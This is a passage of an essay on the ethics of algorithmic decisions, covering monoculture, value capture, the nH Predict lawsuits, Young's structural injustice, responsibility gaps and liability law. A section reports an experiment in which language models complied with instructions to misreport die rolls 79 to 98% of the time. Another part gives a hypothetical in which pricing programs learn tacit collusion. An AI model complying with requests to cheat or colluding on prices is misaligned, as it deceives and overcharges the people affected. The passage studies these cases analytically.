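Rudin's argument is weaker for images, sound and text, where complex models tend to have the largest advantage. Even with simple data, finding a short and accurate set of rules can take a lot of skill and computing time, and a company can't charge much for rules that a customer could copy onto a card. When the opaque model is more accurate, people have to decide how many extra mistakes they would accept to get a readable one, which is also a value judgement.

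A readable rule can still be unfair. Rudin's example classes a 19-year-old man with no record as a likely offender and a 40-year-old woman with three previous offences as an unlikely one. But anyone who reads the rule can see this, and the man can object to the use of his age and sex without a statistician's help.

### The same mistake everywhere

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that an employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, usually doesn't wrong her, unless the reason is discriminatory or breaks a promise. The employer mostly harms itself, and she can apply elsewhere. But they see a moral problem when every employer rejects her for the same reason.

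Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so probably everyone gets at least one offer. If all five use the same software, they refuse the same 200 people, who can't get a loan from any of them. Each lender makes 200 mistakes in both cases, so an auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

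No lender intends to shut these people out. Each may have bought the software because it was cheaper than building its own. Creel and Hellman note that by 2021 more than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same service, HireVue, to screen job applicants. Breaking up a dominant supplier might not be enough, because programs that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech, and found that they failed on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Improving one system rarely helped the people whom all of them failed.

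Competition could help. A lender with a different tool would approve about 160 of the 200 excluded people, and they would be good customers whom no other lender wanted. But that lender needs data its rivals don't have, or it may repeat their mistakes.

Independent mistakes aren't always better. If the shared software wrongly refuses only 2% of applicants, it shuts out 20 people completely but cuts the total number of wrongful refusals from 1,000 to 100. Human lenders who share a prejudice can also exclude the same people everywhere. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same applicants don't lose every time. Lenders could limit this to borderline cases, where it would cost them least. Vredenburgh argues that when banks use several different scoring models, a customer has less need for a personal explanation from any one bank.

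### When people adopt the measure as their goal

Nguyen's best-known objection is that measures can change the values of the people who work with them, which he calls value capture. A person or group begins with rich and subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to think in terms of that version. For example, someone buys a step counter to improve her health and ends up caring about steps even when her knees hurt. Nguyen also gives the example of American law school rankings. Before the rankings, applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal education, but many came to want the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

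This differs from Goodhart's law, where people still want the original goal and may notice that the measure no longer tracks it. Suppose the head of product at the company with the three posts chose to measure clicks because she wanted a feed that readers would be glad to have seen. After five years of bonuses for clicks, she may think that a good feed is one that people click on. Readers' low ratings would then seem irrelevant to her, and she wouldn't look for a better measure.

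Delegation could make value capture more likely, because software needs a precise target and employees see its scores all day. If the score is opaque, they will find it harder to see what it leaves out. But exam grades and sales targets have long had similar effects, so value capture isn't specific to software. People need to get their values from somewhere, and a crude goal such as 8,000 steps a day may help a person who has been meaning to exercise for years. A large organisation can hardly coordinate its staff without shared measures. Nguyen's examples show that value capture happens, but not how often, or whether opaque systems make it worse.

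### Predicting when care should end

STAT reported that managers at the insurer UnitedHealth set a target of this kind, telling staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimates. If the target applied to each patient, an employee would have less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day prediction. If it applied to the average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

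The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays private insurers a largely fixed amount per member to cover older people. Shorter stays therefore save the insurer money. When a patient's recovery is uncertain, deciding how long a stay should last means weighing the harm to the patient of leaving too early against the cost to the insurer of staying too long, and the insurer has an interest in giving more weight to the cost.

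A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024, based on UnitedHealth's own records, that the company refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the rise, since the company changed other procedures in the same period. They also don't establish how many of the refusals were wrong.

The claim that the tool overrode doctors' judgement is still an allegation. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, arguing that the company relied on nH Predict despite knowing that it was often wrong. According to the lawsuit, nine in ten appeals succeeded. Cofone writes that the company knew this figure, but no court has found that it did. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a tool to support care and does not make coverage decisions.

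In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let them continue with the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients. Neither that ruling nor the March 2026 order decided whether the claims were true. The order requires the company to hand over its policies, training materials, records of employees' performance, and documents about its internal AI review board, which could show whether staff were free to depart from the prediction. By June 2026 the case had not gone to trial.

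Humana, a competing insurer, has used the same tool and faces a similar lawsuit, so a patient who switched insurers might have received the same prediction again. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have allowed insurers to use such software only if they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. That rule is hard to enforce from outside, because an employee who follows the prediction can nearly always find something in the patient's file to support it, and a simpler model would not solve this problem. Cofone argues that regulators could have spotted the change years earlier if UnitedHealth had been required to publish how often it refused care.

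## Who answers for an outcome no one chose

The families suing UnitedHealth have identified a company they hold responsible. But someone who can't find a home she can afford, or who overpays because two shops' pricing programs have learned not to undercut each other, may find that everyone involved behaved acceptably. Philosophers disagree about whether she has suffered an injustice and who should address it.

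### Sandy's search for a home

The best-known account of injustice without a wrongdoer comes from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she imagines Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. Flats near the mall are scarce and expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord then asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as most landlords there do. Sandy no longer has the money and may become homeless.

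Sandy hasn't broken any rules, and neither have the developer, the landlord or the agent. But Young denies that Sandy is merely unlucky, as she would be if lightning had struck her. Anyone could have predicted that some people in such a city would be unable to find decent housing. The shortage results from where planners put roads, which buildings banks will finance and where richer people want to live. Young calls this a structural injustice. According to *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), such an injustice exists when institutions and people's ordinary actions together put large groups under a constant threat of domination, or of lacking the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain power or plenty.

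Hayek, who thought that only conduct could be unjust, would presumably call Sandy unfortunate. Young briefly gives her reasons for disagreeing, admits that some people will dispute them, and assumes for the rest of the lecture that Sandy suffers an injustice. Her reasons seem incomplete, because a predictable shortage with social causes would look more like a misfortune if nobody could relieve it without making other people homeless. Young needs to add that people could change the rules without unreasonable sacrifice, which makes her view close to Plant's. Whether Sandy suffers an injustice therefore depends partly on which housing policies work, and economists disagree about that.

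### Blame for the past and responsibility for change

We usually assign responsibility for a harm by asking who caused it and whether they acted voluntarily and with enough knowledge. If so, we blame them, punish them or make them pay. Young calls this the liability model and wants to keep it for cases such as a landlord who neglects his building or a bank that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods. But no one can trace Sandy's problem to a particular couple who bought a flat in the city centre, even if thousands of such purchases pushed up prices. The liability model also treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal situation, but in Sandy's case the normal situation is itself unacceptable.

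Young therefore adds the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. Since nobody can change a housing market alone, they have to organise with others, often to change the law. They have some freedom in how they do this, unlike someone who has to repay a debt. Sandy shares the responsibility too, though Young doesn't blame her. Young thinks people in Sandy's position often understand best what is going wrong.

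Young also has a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, and she expects them to cooperate more readily if nobody blames them. Barry and Ferracioli doubt this in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, arguing that the campaign against sweatshops won over ordinary shoppers partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike. Neither side offers much evidence, and the answer may well vary from one campaign to another.

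### Four grounds for dividing the work

Most people contribute to many unjust processes and can't work on all of them. In her 2003 lecture, Young suggested that they consider their connection to an injustice, their power over it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in changing it. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, connection gives people a share of responsibility, and the work is divided according to power, privilege, interest and collective ability. The table applies these four grounds to the careers advertisement that reached more men because women's attention cost more.

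| Ground | Who should do more | The careers advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Power | People who can influence the process | Facebook, which can change how its software responds to prices |
| Privilege | People who benefit and could adapt to a change without hardship | Men in the field, who face fewer rival applicants |
| Interest | People whom the process harms | Women looking for work |
| Collective ability | People who already belong to a group that can act together | Professional associations whose members advertise many jobs |

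As Young acknowledges, the people with the most power often benefit from keeping things as they are, so others may have to pressure them.

Those who have power in her sense can often absorb extra costs. Her main example in 2005 is the clothing industry, where small factories in poor countries operate close to bankruptcy and say they would lose orders if they raised wages. The famous retailers they supply usually make large profits. Workers' wages often come to less than 6% of the shop price, or £3 on a £50 jacket. A 50% pay rise would therefore add no more than £1.50 to the price, if the companies in between didn't add their own margin. A factory owner who paid for the rise alone might go out of business, but a large retailer could afford it. A government could also enforce the same minimum wage in every local factory.

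### Whether the account lets the powerful off

Barry and Ferracioli think that Young gives up on liability too soon. She worries that blaming some people absolves the rest, but a court can hold many people liable for the same harm. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down Tony's house. Both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Similarly, a factory owner's guilt doesn't excuse a retailer who keeps demanding lower costs. Barry and Ferracioli also believe that the politicians who decided how much to spend on social housing, and their supporters, did wrong Sandy.

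Their more serious objection is that a purely forward-looking model of responsibility disregards past failures to act. Suppose two companies could each spend £1 million this year to reduce a harm, and only one does. If past failures don't count, both companies will have the same responsibility in ten years, and the one that did nothing will have saved £1 million. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, similarly thinks that people who ignore such a responsibility for long enough become guilty.

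Young could accept this without giving up much. She already allows us to criticise people who do too little, and blame seems appropriate if they knew about the harm, could have reduced it and decided not to. The social connection model would then determine who has to act, and the liability model would apply to those who refuse.

Without this change, Young's account fits a home buyer much better than a large company. When Facebook limited its partial remedy in 2020, it had measured the side effect and controlled the formula. Young never says that sharing responsibility clears anyone of a specific wrong, but a company in Facebook's position might welcome the idea that everyone shares responsibility and nobody is to blame.

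### Machines that keep learning

In Sandy's case, nobody seems blameworthy because so many people are involved. Some philosophers think a machine can create a responsibility gap even when it has only one manufacturer and one operator.

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer meets this condition by specifying how it will behave under certain conditions, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as specified. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own rules after leaving the factory, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do and the operator can't fully control it. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible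 for some of its actions, so we must either stop using such machines or accept the gap. One of his examples is a lift that learns to anticipate its passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting.

To test the argument, suppose a woman who owns a garden centre buys a learning program to set her prices and tells it to earn as much as possible over the year. The only other garden centre in town has done the same. By June both charge £24 for a rose bush that would cost £20 if they competed. She knew the program's objective, but she didn't know that the two programs would learn to punish each other's price cuts. If Matthias is right, neither she nor the software company is responsible for the extra £4.

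This follows only if she had to be able to predict the particular result, and we often expect less than that. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is still responsible for the bite. The garden centre's owner knew that the program would try whatever raised profits, and she can see the prices it sets. She may have a good excuse in the first few weeks, but any gap in responsibility closes once she ought to have noticed the problem. By June she has had time to wonder why roses cost so much more than last year, and she could have set a maximum price at the start.

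### A weapon that chooses its targets

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war. He claims that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they couldn't predict. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target either, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame her. We can't hold the aircraft responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer. Since no one is left to hold responsible, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

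Sparrow's argument about the officer is the least convincing. He accepts that officers are responsible when they fire ordinary long-range weapons that may miss, because they accepted the risk of missing. An officer who knows that an aircraft may choose the wrong target has also accepted a risk, and one who has no idea how it will behave is reckless to send it.

The owner of the garden centre also took a risk, though a much smaller one. But Sparrow's conclusion wouldn't apply to her even if no one were responsible for her prices, because while people may reasonably insist that someone answer for every death in a war, hardly anyone thinks the same about every high price. His argument is more relevant to software that screens calls about child abuse, because a child may die if it makes a mistake.

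### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The garden centre may have only some of them.

| Gap | What is missing | The garden centre |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Possibly nobody, until the owner should have noticed the prices |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the result to the people it affects | The owner can say why she bought the program, but not why it chose £24 |
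| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | No gap, unless a public body uses the program, for example to set rents for market stalls |
| Active responsibility | Someone who recognises a duty to prevent the harm beforehand | Neither the owner nor the software company thinks it is her or its job to check for collusion |

Dividing the gaps is useful because fixing one may do nothing for another. If the program explained every price perfectly, the owner could answer customers' questions, but still no one would be checking for collusion. The gap in active responsibility may be the most important, because people can close it before any customer overpays. The software company could test its program against a copy of itself, or the contract could require the owner to run that test.

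*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes how this gap can arise when one group builds a tool and another uses it. The builders understand the mathematics and the users understand the work, so each may assume that a problem is the other's responsibility. In the paper's example, a manager who plans delivery routes by hand rarely finds the shortest one, which leaves the driver some spare time. Software finds a shorter route, and the driver no longer has time for a proper lunch break. Neither the manager nor the builder chose this outcome. The manager only asked for efficient routes, and the builder minimised distance because that is the usual objective.

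Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to make systems respond to relevant human reasons, and to ensure that at least one person understands both what a system can do and their own moral role in using it. That would help the driver and the garden centre's customers, but it costs money that a company with little slack will try to save.

### Two sceptics

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible isn't a single practice. We can ask people for their reasons, think less of them for what they did or demand that they make amends. When one of these doesn't fit, another may. The garden centre's owner can explain why she asked for the highest possible profit. Customers can also think her careless for ignoring the labels, and ask for their £4 back. Tigard suggests that some of these practices could extend to machines, since people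 can correct a machine that behaves badly. This is less persuasive, because retraining the program might lower the price of roses, but a customer who wants an apology would still need one from a person.

In 2022, Peter Königs asked when exactly responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why they would matter. No sensible theory would excuse a man who sends an autonomous drone to kill his neighbour merely because the drone chose the route. If people are also responsible when they use machines carelessly, the only gaps left may be cases in which everyone took proper care. Königs is not convinced that responsibility gaps would have bad consequences or make it impossible to fight a war justly. If the garden centre's owner took proper care, the overcharging was an accident. Customers might reasonably want a refund, but it isn't obvious that they also need someone to blame.

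Königs's second answer depends partly on how people behave. If they behave worse when they act through a machine, gaps do have bad consequences, because fewer people will take proper care. Psychologists and economists have tested whether this happens.

### What delegation does to honesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for every point they reported, so an honest person would make about 35 cents and someone who always claimed a six would make 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report them.

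| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set the machine a goal, on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked the machine to report a false number. The researchers didn't expect the fall from 95% to 75% among participants who wrote rules, and their explanation doesn't account for it, because those participants had to state exactly which false numbers they wanted.

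The last row needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. Some of those who chose a middle setting may have thought it a fair compromise rather than a lie. The main results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people. So setting a goal probably leads to more false reports, but we can't conclude that 85% of people are willing to lie.

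In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method they were offered, and the honesty rates were much the same. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could set a goal or choose examples. Since that didn't happen, people don't seem to have been looking for a way to cheat, though they may have used one when it was available.

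Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, for a person and for a language model. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply. Given such instructions, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' cheating most, but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but an employer who replaces staff with software may lose people who would have refused to cheat.

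These results weaken the garden centre owner's excuse. Telling a program to make as much profit as possible is like turning the dial all the way to one end. She may not have known what it would do, but the experiments suggest that people sometimes give a program a goal to get a result they wouldn't have produced themselves.

### Human delegates

People can also avoid responsibility by delegating to other people. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants repeatedly either decide how much money to share with another person or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants tended to choose the agents who would give away least. Participants didn't have to tell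 agents to share less, because an agent who wanted to be hired again only had to notice who was getting the work, much as Alchian's firms copy whatever seems to succeed. Each side could then hold the other responsible, the participant because the agent had decided and the agent because the participant had wanted this outcome.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets blamed for an unfair choice when someone delegates it. One participant could give everyone in a group of four 5 points, or give 9 points each to herself and a delegate and 1 point each to the other two. She could also let the delegate choose between these options. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to take points away from people. When the delegate had made the unfair choice, the delegate received most of the punishment, and the person who had delegated largely escaped it. A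 computer program acting as the delegate would have no points to lose, so people might punish the person who used it, or nobody.

Delegation can also make people more generous. In the experiment reported in *Delegation to artificial agents*, group members had to contribute enough money between them or risk losing what they had left. Groups cooperated more when their members chose artificial agents to play for them. One explanation is that people who choose an agent in advance commit themselves to contributing, and can't hold back later even if they are tempted to or become annoyed with the others. Delegation may therefore help when people would be tempted during the task, but do harm when it lets them avoid saying what they want.

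### Liability that needs no fault

A court can make someone pay for a harm without deciding that anyone was to blame. Under strict liability, a tiger's owner has to pay if it escapes and injures someone, however good the fence was. Strict liability suits complex software because an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

Suppose a company sells software to hospitals and expects it to injure ten patients a year, at a cost of £100,000 each. Extra testing would cost £200,000 and prevent three of the injuries, so it is worth doing. But if patients have to prove carelessness, and the software is too complex for them to do so, the company pays no compensation either way and saves £200,000 by skipping the tests. Under strict liability it would pay £1 million without the tests and £900,000 with them, so it would have a reason to test. It would still owe £700,000 for injuries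 the tests couldn't prevent, and would probably pass some of this on to the hospitals. Some useful software might become too expensive, and a small company without insurance could go bankrupt before it had paid everyone.

Since 1985 European law has made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

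Injured people must normally show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider whether it can keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by saying, as Matthias might, that the software learned the dangerous behaviour later. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

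Liability under the directive still depends partly on what the company could have known. Courts must decide how safe the software should have been. In most cases a company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss and discrimination aren't enough by themselves, so the customer who paid £24 for a rose bush couldn't sue under the directive, and neither could a European woman who never saw the careers advertisement. A patient whose illness got worse because software passed her over might have a claim. A teenager with diagnosed depression might too, but the directive doesn't treat information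 as a product, so she would have to show that the defect was in the software and not in the posts. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault. That law might have helped victims of discrimination, but in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

Strict liability wouldn't help Sandy, because no defective product caused her problem. Young includes it in the liability model because, like blame, it picks out particular people to answer for something that has already happened. Since 1974, New Zealand has spread the cost of accidents more widely through a public scheme funded by taxes and levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. The scheme compensates people for accidental injuries, and in return they mostly can't sue. A levy on companies that sell or use software could similarly compensate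 people for harms to which many companies had contributed. But a company that pays the same levy whatever it does has little reason to be careful. The levy would therefore have to depend on how much harm each company's systems had caused, which nobody can measure for many of these outcomes.
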